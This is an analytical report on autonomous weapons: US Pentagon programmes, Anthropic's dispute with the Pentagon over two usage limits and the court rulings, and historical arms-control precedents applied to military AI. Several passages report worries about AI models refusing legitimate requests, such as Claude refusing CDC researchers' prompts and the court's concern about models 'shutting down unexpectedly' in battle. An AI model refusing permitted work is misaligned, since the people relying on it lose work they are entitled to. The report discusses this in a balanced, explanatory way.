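The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in August 2023. It wanted thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. By the deadline the armed forces had received only hundreds, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Ukraine, by comparison, was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more systems were on contract and described the result as major progress. In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and moved it into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Defense One (2026) reported.

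Replicator was delayed even though everyone involved said they were in a hurry, which fits the history of armed forces adopting useful technology late. The program is also a poor guide to the number of autonomous weapons, because the purchases the Pentagon called "autonomous" included reconnaissance drones and the Switchblade 600, a small flying bomb whose operator picks the target.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, ordered it to become an "AI-first" force and to put the newest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He chose seven projects to set the pace. One of them, Swarm Forge, would test new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the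 sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not explain what he meant by alignment.

The memo does not order the removal of people from decisions to kill. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that Hegseth left out the ethical use of AI but did not explicitly cancel the department's preference for human control. The existing rule, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders a lot of freedom. Hegseth may have weakened the directive indirectly by listing testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding and by creating a board that can waive any requirement not in a statute. The directive is department policy, so the board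 could apparently waive parts of it.

In April the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). An official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of all uncrewed programmes, including training and maintenance, so some of this roughly 240-fold increase comes from counting existing work under a new heading. Even so, a single drone office would receive 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon wanted, whereas all military AI had made up roughly 1 percent of the budget a year earlier.

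The whole request was 42 percent larger than the previous budget. If Congress approved it, American military spending would grow much faster than the 10 percent a year that Michael Wallace took as a sign of an arms race. But his definition also requires a comparable rival to be doing the same, and the United States was fighting Iran.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach its first working form by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January. The project's leaders also planned to tell the services to create careers in robotics, which may matter more than buying any particular drone if Stephen Rosen is right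 about the importance of career paths.

The command "remains a concept", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). The president can create a command, but the Senate would have to confirm its leader, and the budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with more limited powers. The Army has ordered its staff to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats, for use by the 2028 fiscal year. The project's leaders promised in October to use combat performance and competitions to decide which systems to keep, but they gave no date for the first tests, according to MeriTalk.

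### Disputed attacks, and the other military powers

The case most often cited as the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described fighting a year earlier, in which drones had pursued the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, and wrote that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Its account is good evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya, but weak evidence of an autonomous attack. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had selected anyone by itself or killed anybody, and it published no software records or witness accounts that could settle the question. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone cannot attack unless an operator chooses the target.

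The evidence for a Russian drone, the V2U, is somewhat better. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia was using it near Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine, and that it could search for and select targets by itself. In wrecks of the drone, the Ukrainians had found a small Chinese computer built around an American Nvidia processor. Anyone can buy such parts, and they are powerful enough to recognise vehicles. But wreckage cannot show whether a person approved the drone's last attack, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Military experts told UNN that the two countries' AI drones work in much the same way, though one expert said Russia was perhaps a step or two behind in some areas.

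China is the hardest of the large powers to judge because it has not fought a major war since 1979. In September 2025 it paraded several uncrewed combat aircraft through Beijing. Reuters reported the following month that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a vehicle that used the Chinese AI model DeepSeek to carry out support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Governments choose what to display at parades and sales events, so these events don't establish whether a brigade has the equipment or has learned to use it.

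| System | Who selects the target | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx and Aegis in automatic mode | Software, under rules the crew sets | Deployed since the 1980s |
| Harpy | Software, within an area the crew chooses | Deployed since the 1990s |
| Drones with terminal guidance | The pilot | Deployed by Ukraine and Russia |
| Hornet and V2U | Disputed | Deployed |
| Maven, Lavender and the Gospel | A person, from the software's proposals | Deployed |
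| AI pilots on the X-62A and Gripen E | No live attacks | Tested |
| Kızılelma in air combat | Not clear from the company's account | Tested |
| US Army autonomous artillery and vehicles | Not stated | Announced for fiscal 2028 |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Not a weapon | Announced for October 2027 |

Russian and Chinese warships also carry automatic guns much like Phalanx. In a narrow sense, the claim that every major power will build autonomous weapons is already true, but few campaigners object to guns that shoot down missiles. Most of the evidence for autonomous weapons that hunt vehicles or people concerns Russia and Ukraine, which are at war with each other, and even there nobody outside their armed forces knows how often a person still decides whether to attack.

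## Can companies and engineers refuse, and does refusal change anything?

Civilian companies built most of the AI that armed forces now want, so those companies and their engineers can try to withhold it. The usual reply is that somebody else will do the work if they don't, which is the inevitability argument applied to companies instead of states. The reply's strength depends on how many others could do the work, how long they would take, and whether the government can force the refuser to do it anyway.

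Suppose a project needs one willing supplier, and each capable company has an 80 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If only two companies can do the work, the chance that both refuse is 64 percent. With five companies it is 33 percent, and with twenty it is about 1 percent. Widespread reluctance is therefore unlikely to stop a project that many companies could take on. In practice, one company's refusal can also affect the others. A company may refuse after seeing a rival refuse and prosper, but probably won't if the rival suffered for it.

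Refusal can matter even if a substitute is certain to appear, because the substitute may arrive late or work badly. If nobody can match a company's product for two years, its refusal can delay the army by two years or make it accept something worse. One engineer's refusal rarely has that effect unless she has scarce skills or her colleagues leave with her.

Governments can also compel companies to supply them. The US Defense Production Act lets the president make companies prioritise defence orders, although it is less clear whether he can use it to make a company drop its conditions on how customers use a product. Chinese companies are much less able to refuse their government, so refusals by American engineers may do nothing to slow China, their country's main rival.

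### Refusals before 2026

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. After the war, an engineer working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused, in a letter that The Atlantic published in January 1947. He pointed out that the engineer could request the paper from the government, which owned it, so he can't have expected his refusal to stop the missile. He did not want to take part himself. The argument that someone else will do the work anyway doesn't apply to that reason, because it concerns only results.

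In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, including Palantir. The protest changed who did the work and may also have slowed it, but it is hard to say by how much.

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its rules, though it still prohibited using its products to develop weapons. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. Both companies were legally free to keep their rules or change them.

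By July 2025 the Pentagon had made agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). With four suppliers of broadly similar models, the Pentagon could expect to replace any one of them.

### The two uses that Anthropic ruled out

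American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January Pete Hegseth's "AI-first" memo required a similar clause in every Pentagon AI contract.

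Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each of the two limits. He said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake might be. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. A better model might remove his objection to autonomous warfare, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

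The word "lawful" mattered because many American limits on autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, are not laws. If the Pentagon relaxed it, a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have no say, but a limit written into the supplier's contract would still apply.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

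These threats are hard to reconcile. A government would have little reason to compel Anthropic to supply Claude if it could easily replace the model, and it would hardly want to depend on a company it thought might sabotage its systems. Hegseth may just have been bargaining, but if he meant the threat to compel Anthropic, he had less confidence in the other vendors than he claimed.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic,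 which he accused of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. The next morning, his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, was still exchanging draft contracts with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here".

### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the designations in California and in Washington. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the law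 at issue covered sabotage by an "adversary", not an open disagreement over a contract.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, handled the designation under the other law and in April refused to suspend it. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

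Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. He thought training Claude to decline certain tasks counted as manipulation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the same reading could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

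Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant supply chain risk to refer to sabotage and deceit. She wrote that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's successor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Both rulings can stand, since they apply different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while Katsas concluded that it was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

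Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every government contractor, CNA reported. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not ruled on the request by the end of November.

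### Is a supplier's limit a danger to the army?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander might discover a model's limits in the middle of a battle. Suppose a ship's crew depends on a model to help intercept missiles, and the newest version has learned to avoid anything that resembles autonomous warfare. It might decline a request when the crew has seconds left. Katsas took this danger seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

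Another argument concerns who should decide. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, said that a company may decline the government's business, but he objected to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who fights a war badly.

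The government offered some evidence that the danger was real. Claude had refused prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) says that, according to press reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

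Each item is weaker than it first appears. The disease researchers were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. The two limits were only contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

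Katsas had a reasonable answer to the last point. The Pentagon will want newer models, and Anthropic, which trains them, could build its limits into the next version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test new versions before using them, but no test can include every request a crew might make in a war.

However, this is true of any company's model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, and argued instead that it didn't trust Anthropic. A company that has accepted all lawful uses of its model has one fewer possible motive for training it to refuse, but the model could still refuse, or do something worse, because of an unintended flaw.

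Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails. If an engine maker believes its engine will stall above a certain height, it should say so and be free not to sell the engine for use higher than that. Amodei made this argument in emails to Michael, writing that the limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave" and not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise.

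The Pentagon could fairly reply that it can test the engine itself, but reliability was not Anthropic's only reason for refusing. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and erode the purpose its founders created it for. It also markets itself to other customers as the careful AI company, so refusing was not obviously bad for business.

The timing of a limit probably matters more than the motive for it. If a supplier states its limits before the sale, an army can plan around them or buy from somebody else, but it can't plan around a supplier who wants to judge each case by telephone. An army could have planned around Anthropic's written terms, but the arrangement for exceptions that Michael described would have been a military problem.

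### What Anthropic's refusal changed

The Pentagon found another supplier within hours of the break, when OpenAI announced a deal with it. In a staff memo that the press later obtained, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the customer, so his opinion is poor evidence of how strict OpenAI's terms were.

Removing Claude took the Pentagon much longer than signing a new contract. Its chief information officer gave offices up to 180 days to stop using it, and American forces meanwhile used Claude in the war against Iran. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was no longer using it for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The change took less than nine months. Because the Pentagon kept using Claude during the transition, Anthropic's refusal caused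 no obvious interruption to the fighting.

Michael also told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two limits in the California order and are hard to reconcile with Claude's use in the Maven system during the Iran war. The two limits allowed that use because a person still approved each attack.

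Anthropic therefore did not refuse the work where refusal would probably have had the most effect. Only a few companies can build a model like Claude, and armed forces have mostly used such models for decision support. Drones with terminal guidance need only a small image-recognition program, which many companies can write, so withholding Claude from autonomous warfare does very little to delay these drones. Refusing to help choose targets in Iran might have caused some delay, but Anthropic was willing to do that work.

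The refusal cost Anthropic money. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed the figure. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. But Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Anthropic can afford to lose the Pentagon's business because it has so many civilian customers, but a start-up that makes only military drones could not.

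The case may discourage other suppliers from asking for limits. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning. The ban's reach is still uncertain because, as Steptoe noted in October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Even so, a smaller contractor might not ask for limits if it could lose other customers as well as the contract.

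Anthropic did not get the terms it wanted. It might have got them with less publicity, because Michael was close to a deal in March, and Lin thought the government would plausibly have made one quietly after the public punishment. Nobody outside the talks knows how much of the two limits such a deal would have kept. But publicity brought Anthropic allies, including OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief supporting it, and led to a lawsuit that put the Pentagon's demands and much of the negotiation on the public record.

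Amodei has called for regulation of all the leading American AI companies. If such a law covered military uses, it would greatly weaken the replacement argument inside the United States, because no American supplier could win a contract by accepting what another had refused. But it would strengthen the Pentagon's objection that China's suppliers would not be under the same law.

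## Have states ever given up a useful weapon?

A lasting limit on military AI would have to bind rival states as well as American companies. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) covers dozens of past attempts to restrict weapons, which had mixed results. A ban on bullets that expand in the body has largely held since 1899, but some other restrictions collapsed within weeks of the start of a war. The paper also covers the crossbow, which people who think limits are hopeless often cite. Pope Innocent II forbade its use against Christians in 1139, yet it was common in European armies by the end of the century.

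### Poison gas

In 1899 a group of mostly European states agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the French trenches, where it killed or injured about 6,000 men. Germany argued that canisters were not projectiles, although it had already fired gas shells twice, with no effect. Britain used chlorine a few months later.

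The rule failed because both sides were desperate to end the stalemate in the trenches and nobody yet knew how well gas would work. By 1918 they knew that it did little to troops with masks. Gas had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 again banned the use of gas, but states could still own it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy used gas first. All the major powers had stocks of gas in the Second World War, but they did not use it on European battlefields, apart from a few incidents in Poland. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this mainly to fear of retaliation and to the belief that gas would not change the outcome. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany used it to murder prisoners.

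The rule against gas was also clear. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. Britain and Germany had also promised not to bomb each other's civilians, but they still allowed themselves to bomb military targets near cities. In August 1940 German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, and Germany replied with the Blitz. A lost bomber crew could not have broken the rule against gas this way, because the gas was kept in depots under central control.

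The political scientist Richard Price doubts that fear of retaliation and the limited usefulness of gas fully explain why states held back from using it. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he asks why people singled out gas when high explosive also kills horribly, and why armies did not come to accept it as they had other new weapons. He argues that the 1899 ban marked gas as illegitimate before anyone had an effective gas shell, and that the ban drew on an older revulsion against poison. Officers who disliked gas then neglected to prepare for it, which made it less useful when war came.

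The Pacific war partly supports Price's argument about the taboo on gas. Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States, and some American officers wanted to use gas on island garrisons, but President Roosevelt refused. He may also have worried about Japanese gas in China or a German response in Europe, so the taboo may not have been his only reason. Price also shows that the taboo was partly an idea about how "civilised" nations fought each other, and that it did not stop Italy from gassing Ethiopians in the 1930s.

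Egypt later used gas in Yemen, Iraq used it against Iran, and Syria's government used it on its own people before and after joining the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian soldiers, which Russia denied. In most proven cases, the victims had little protection or could not retaliate with chemical weapons. But by 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international inspection.

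### Germs and lasers

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making and keeping biological weapons, but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, which continued into the 1990s. Hiding the work was easier because a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it until Russia's president admitted it in 1992.

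This was cheating on a huge scale, and it is the best historical support for the claim that states cannot trust a ban they cannot verify. However, the United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme, which it had ended in 1969. It had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack and did not need to match the Soviet programme, so this large violation did not end the ban for everyone else.

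States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had made them standard equipment, although a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies can still use lasers to dazzle an enemy for a few seconds or to measure distance, so they gave up little. The ban doesn't provide for inspections, and no army is known to have fielded the banned weapon since. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him.

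### Submarines and missile defence

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship had to stop a merchant ship, search it and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. To do this, a submarine had to surface, where a merchant ship could ram it, and it had no room for prisoners. German submarines mostly followed the rule at the start of the First World War. Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany alternated between attacks and restraint until January 1917, when it began sinking ships around Britain without warning.

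In treaties of 1930 and 1936, states reaffirmed the old rule limiting submarine attacks on merchant ships. Hitler ordered his submarines to obey it in September 1939, but within weeks he was making exceptions. The United States had protested against German submarine attacks in the First World War, but its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule failed because it required submarine crews to give up the concealment that protected them.

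The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 shows a limit working between two hostile powers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build only small missile defences, because a country that could shoot down its rival's missiles might be tempted to strike first, and the rival would build more missiles to get through. They checked on each other by satellite, since interceptor sites and their radars are hard to hide. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar at a Siberian site where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar.

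The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted for 30 years, partly because early interceptors worked badly. The United States closed its only interceptor site after a few months. The treaty also depended on the United States and the Soviet Union being the only states whose missiles mattered. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw, citing the threat of missiles from North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties.

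### Landmines, and what a dangerous neighbour changes

In the mid-1990s, talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) produced only modest new limits on mines, because every state had to agree. Canada then invited willing governments to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside those talks, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, Russia and China never joined. Even so, 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

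Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect in February 2026. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

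Finland had come to think mines more useful, though they were no less horrible than before. Its military had concluded that they would slow an attacker, reduce Finnish casualties and be simple for conscripts to use, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns*. Anna Savolainen's study of Finland's withdrawal from the mine ban treaty for Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, mentions political changes in Finland and the United States but gives most weight to what Finns learned about Russian tactics from the war in Ukraine.

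Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a state at war remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. It has since made and used new mines, including some dropped by drones.

These breaches are serious, but 162 countries remain in the treaty. Norway also borders Russia and has not left, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. A dangerous neighbour makes withdrawal much more likely, but not certain.

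### What makes a limit last

Scharre and Lamberth explain these results by how much states want a limit and how practical it is. States want to restrict weapons that seem horrible, whether because of the injuries they cause or because they could start a war. They resist limits on useful weapons, and usefulness usually outweighs horror. Nuclear weapons are far worse than gas, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon can replace them.

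Whether a limit is practical depends on how clear the line is, how many states must agree, and whether armies can obey the rule in combat. Complete bans have generally done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Whether the limit is legally binding matters much less. States have broken binding treaties, and the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying neutron bombs without a signed agreement.

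Many of these rules survive in wartime because states fear retaliation. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it. But retaliation can deter cheating only if the other side finds out about the cheating, and a secret laboratory is harder to detect than gas on a battlefield.

Formal inspection is rare outside nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in other fields since 1945, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe.

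A weakness of this account is that nobody can measure horror or usefulness independently, so a historian with several conditions and a few dozen cases can always find some combination of conditions that fits the result. It works better as a checklist than as a theory, and it is still worth applying to weapons whose fate is undecided because it suggests where a limit is most likely to fail.

### Three kinds of AI weapon

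The entries below are judgements, and a war could change several of them.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons that target people | Autonomous weapons that target vehicles and radars | AI in nuclear launch decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How horrible it seems | Very | Not very | Extremely |
| How useful it is | Useful, more so for an army short of soldiers | Very useful | Of little use if the state's weapons would survive a first strike |
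| How many states must agree | Many | Many | Nine |
| How clear the line is | Fairly clear | Unclear | Clear for the launch order, unclear for the advice before it |
| What retaliation adds | A strong deterrent between equal armies, none against rebels | Little, since both sides want to use them | A reason for both sides to avoid a more dangerous standoff |
| How easily others can check | Hard | Hard | Very hard |

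Landmines provide a precedent for banning weapons that target people. An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, with no further human decision. The Ottawa treaty bans these mines but permits those designed for vehicles. Some participants in the Geneva talks want to divide autonomous weapons in much the same way.

The division between weapons for vehicles and weapons for people is less secure for software. An anti-tank mine needs far more weight to set it off than a walking soldier provides, but an army could make a drone that hunts trucks hunt people instead by changing its list of targets. Even without that change, the drone will kill truck drivers. A losing army would have a strong reason to change the list, as Germany did when it widened its submarine attacks.

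A complete ban on autonomous weapons that target vehicles and radars looks unlikely. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, and few people find an attack on an empty radar van horrifying. Limits on where and for how long the weapons may search are more realistic. They would permit some uses and forbid others, as the failed rule for submarines did. But they would demand less of those who obey them, because a drone programmed to stay away from towns would miss some targets, whereas a submarine crew that followed the rule could be killed.

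A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions meets most of the conditions. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rule "a person decides" is almost as simple as "no gas". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify this. That matters less than it does for drones, because a country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike is safer keeping a person in charge whatever its rival does. It is harder to limit the influence of AI advice. If software tells a president that missiles are on the way and there are six minutes to respond, the president may formally make the decision but in practice follow the software.

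### Inspecting software

An inspector cannot tell from a drone's hardware whether a person has to approve each attack, and so would need to see the software. The drone's owner has a good reason to refuse, because an enemy who knew how the drone recognised a tank could learn how to fool it.

Access would not settle everything either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts inspecting AI with a problem inspectors solved in the 1980s. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two had different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement exists for a neural network, and experts have no agreed way to work out what it will do from its millions of numbers.

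This difficulty is somewhat smaller for a rule requiring human approval, because the step that waits for an operator to press a key is usually ordinary code outside the neural network, so a programmer can read it. Updates are the bigger obstacle. A state could show inspectors the permitted version of the software one day and send the banned version to every drone the next, whereas building extra missiles takes years.

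Scharre and Lamberth suggest ways round this.

States could limit physical features such as size, range or warhead and ignore the software. A ban on all small armed drones would be far easier to check than a ban on only the autonomous ones. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads. But such limits would also cover weapons that aren't autonomous, and no army in Ukraine would now give up its piloted drones.

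States could agree on rules for behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships must act near other ships, and watch whether the ships comply. This suits peacetime encounters at sea but does not work inside a nuclear command centre. A ship that follows the rules today may also act differently after a software update.

Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so states might be able to track them. Tracking chips could help enforce a limit on very capable systems, but it wouldn't help limit drones that recognise vehicles using a small computer anyone can buy.

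The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armed forces should keep records instead. For every attack, the weapon's control system would store what the operator saw and the order she gave. It would then calculate a short code from the record, and the state would deposit the code with an international body. If another state complained about an attack, investigators could ask for the record and recalculate the code. A different result would show that someone had altered the record. The state would reveal only the record of the disputed attack, not its software. It could still leave an attack out or forge a record before calculating the code, but it would have to do so every time and keep everyone involved quiet.

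None of these methods would catch every violation, but they might not have to. In the simple game with invented numbers, catching a little over a third of violations was enough to deter cheating. Catching them in time would be harder, because a state could prepare an update in secret and send it out on the first day of a war.

### Did states ban only weapons they didn't need?

Sceptics reply that the successful bans prove little because states give up only weapons that aren't very useful. Much of the record supports them. Gas did little to troops with masks, dazzling lasers could replace blinding ones, and many countries that renounced mines did not expect a war. Japan's rulers almost stopped making guns for some 250 years after 1607, but they faced no serious foreign enemy during that time. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannon were more than 200 years old.

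The objection goes too far when it treats usefulness as a fixed property of a weapon, and it is circular if it calls gas useless because nobody used it. By the Second World War, German chemists had developed nerve agents far deadlier than the gases of 1915. The Allies had none, though German leaders seem to have believed they did. German leaders found gas unattractive partly because they expected the Allies to retaliate with it and, if Price is right, partly because decades of disapproval had left armies unready to use it.

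The objection also applies only to bans, and states have accepted other limits on useful weapons. Nuclear weapons are so useful that their owners will not give them up, yet for most of the period from 1972 until the New START treaty expired in February 2026, agreements limited how many the United States and Russia could deploy. Other treaties kept them out of orbit and off the seabed. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them now. South Korea has one of the world's most hostile neighbours, but it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s because it risked losing American protection.

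A narrower version of the objection still holds. States that face a dangerous enemy rarely go without a weapon for long if they think they need it to survive and have nothing to replace it. Finland's return to mines and the failure of the submarine rules both fit this pattern. Terminal guidance is probably such a weapon for Ukraine where jamming cuts the radio link and optical fibre cannot reach. It is much harder to argue that any state needs software to order a nuclear launch, or drones that choose human targets by themselves when a pilot with a working link can do the same job.

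## Can autonomous weapons still be limited by agreement?

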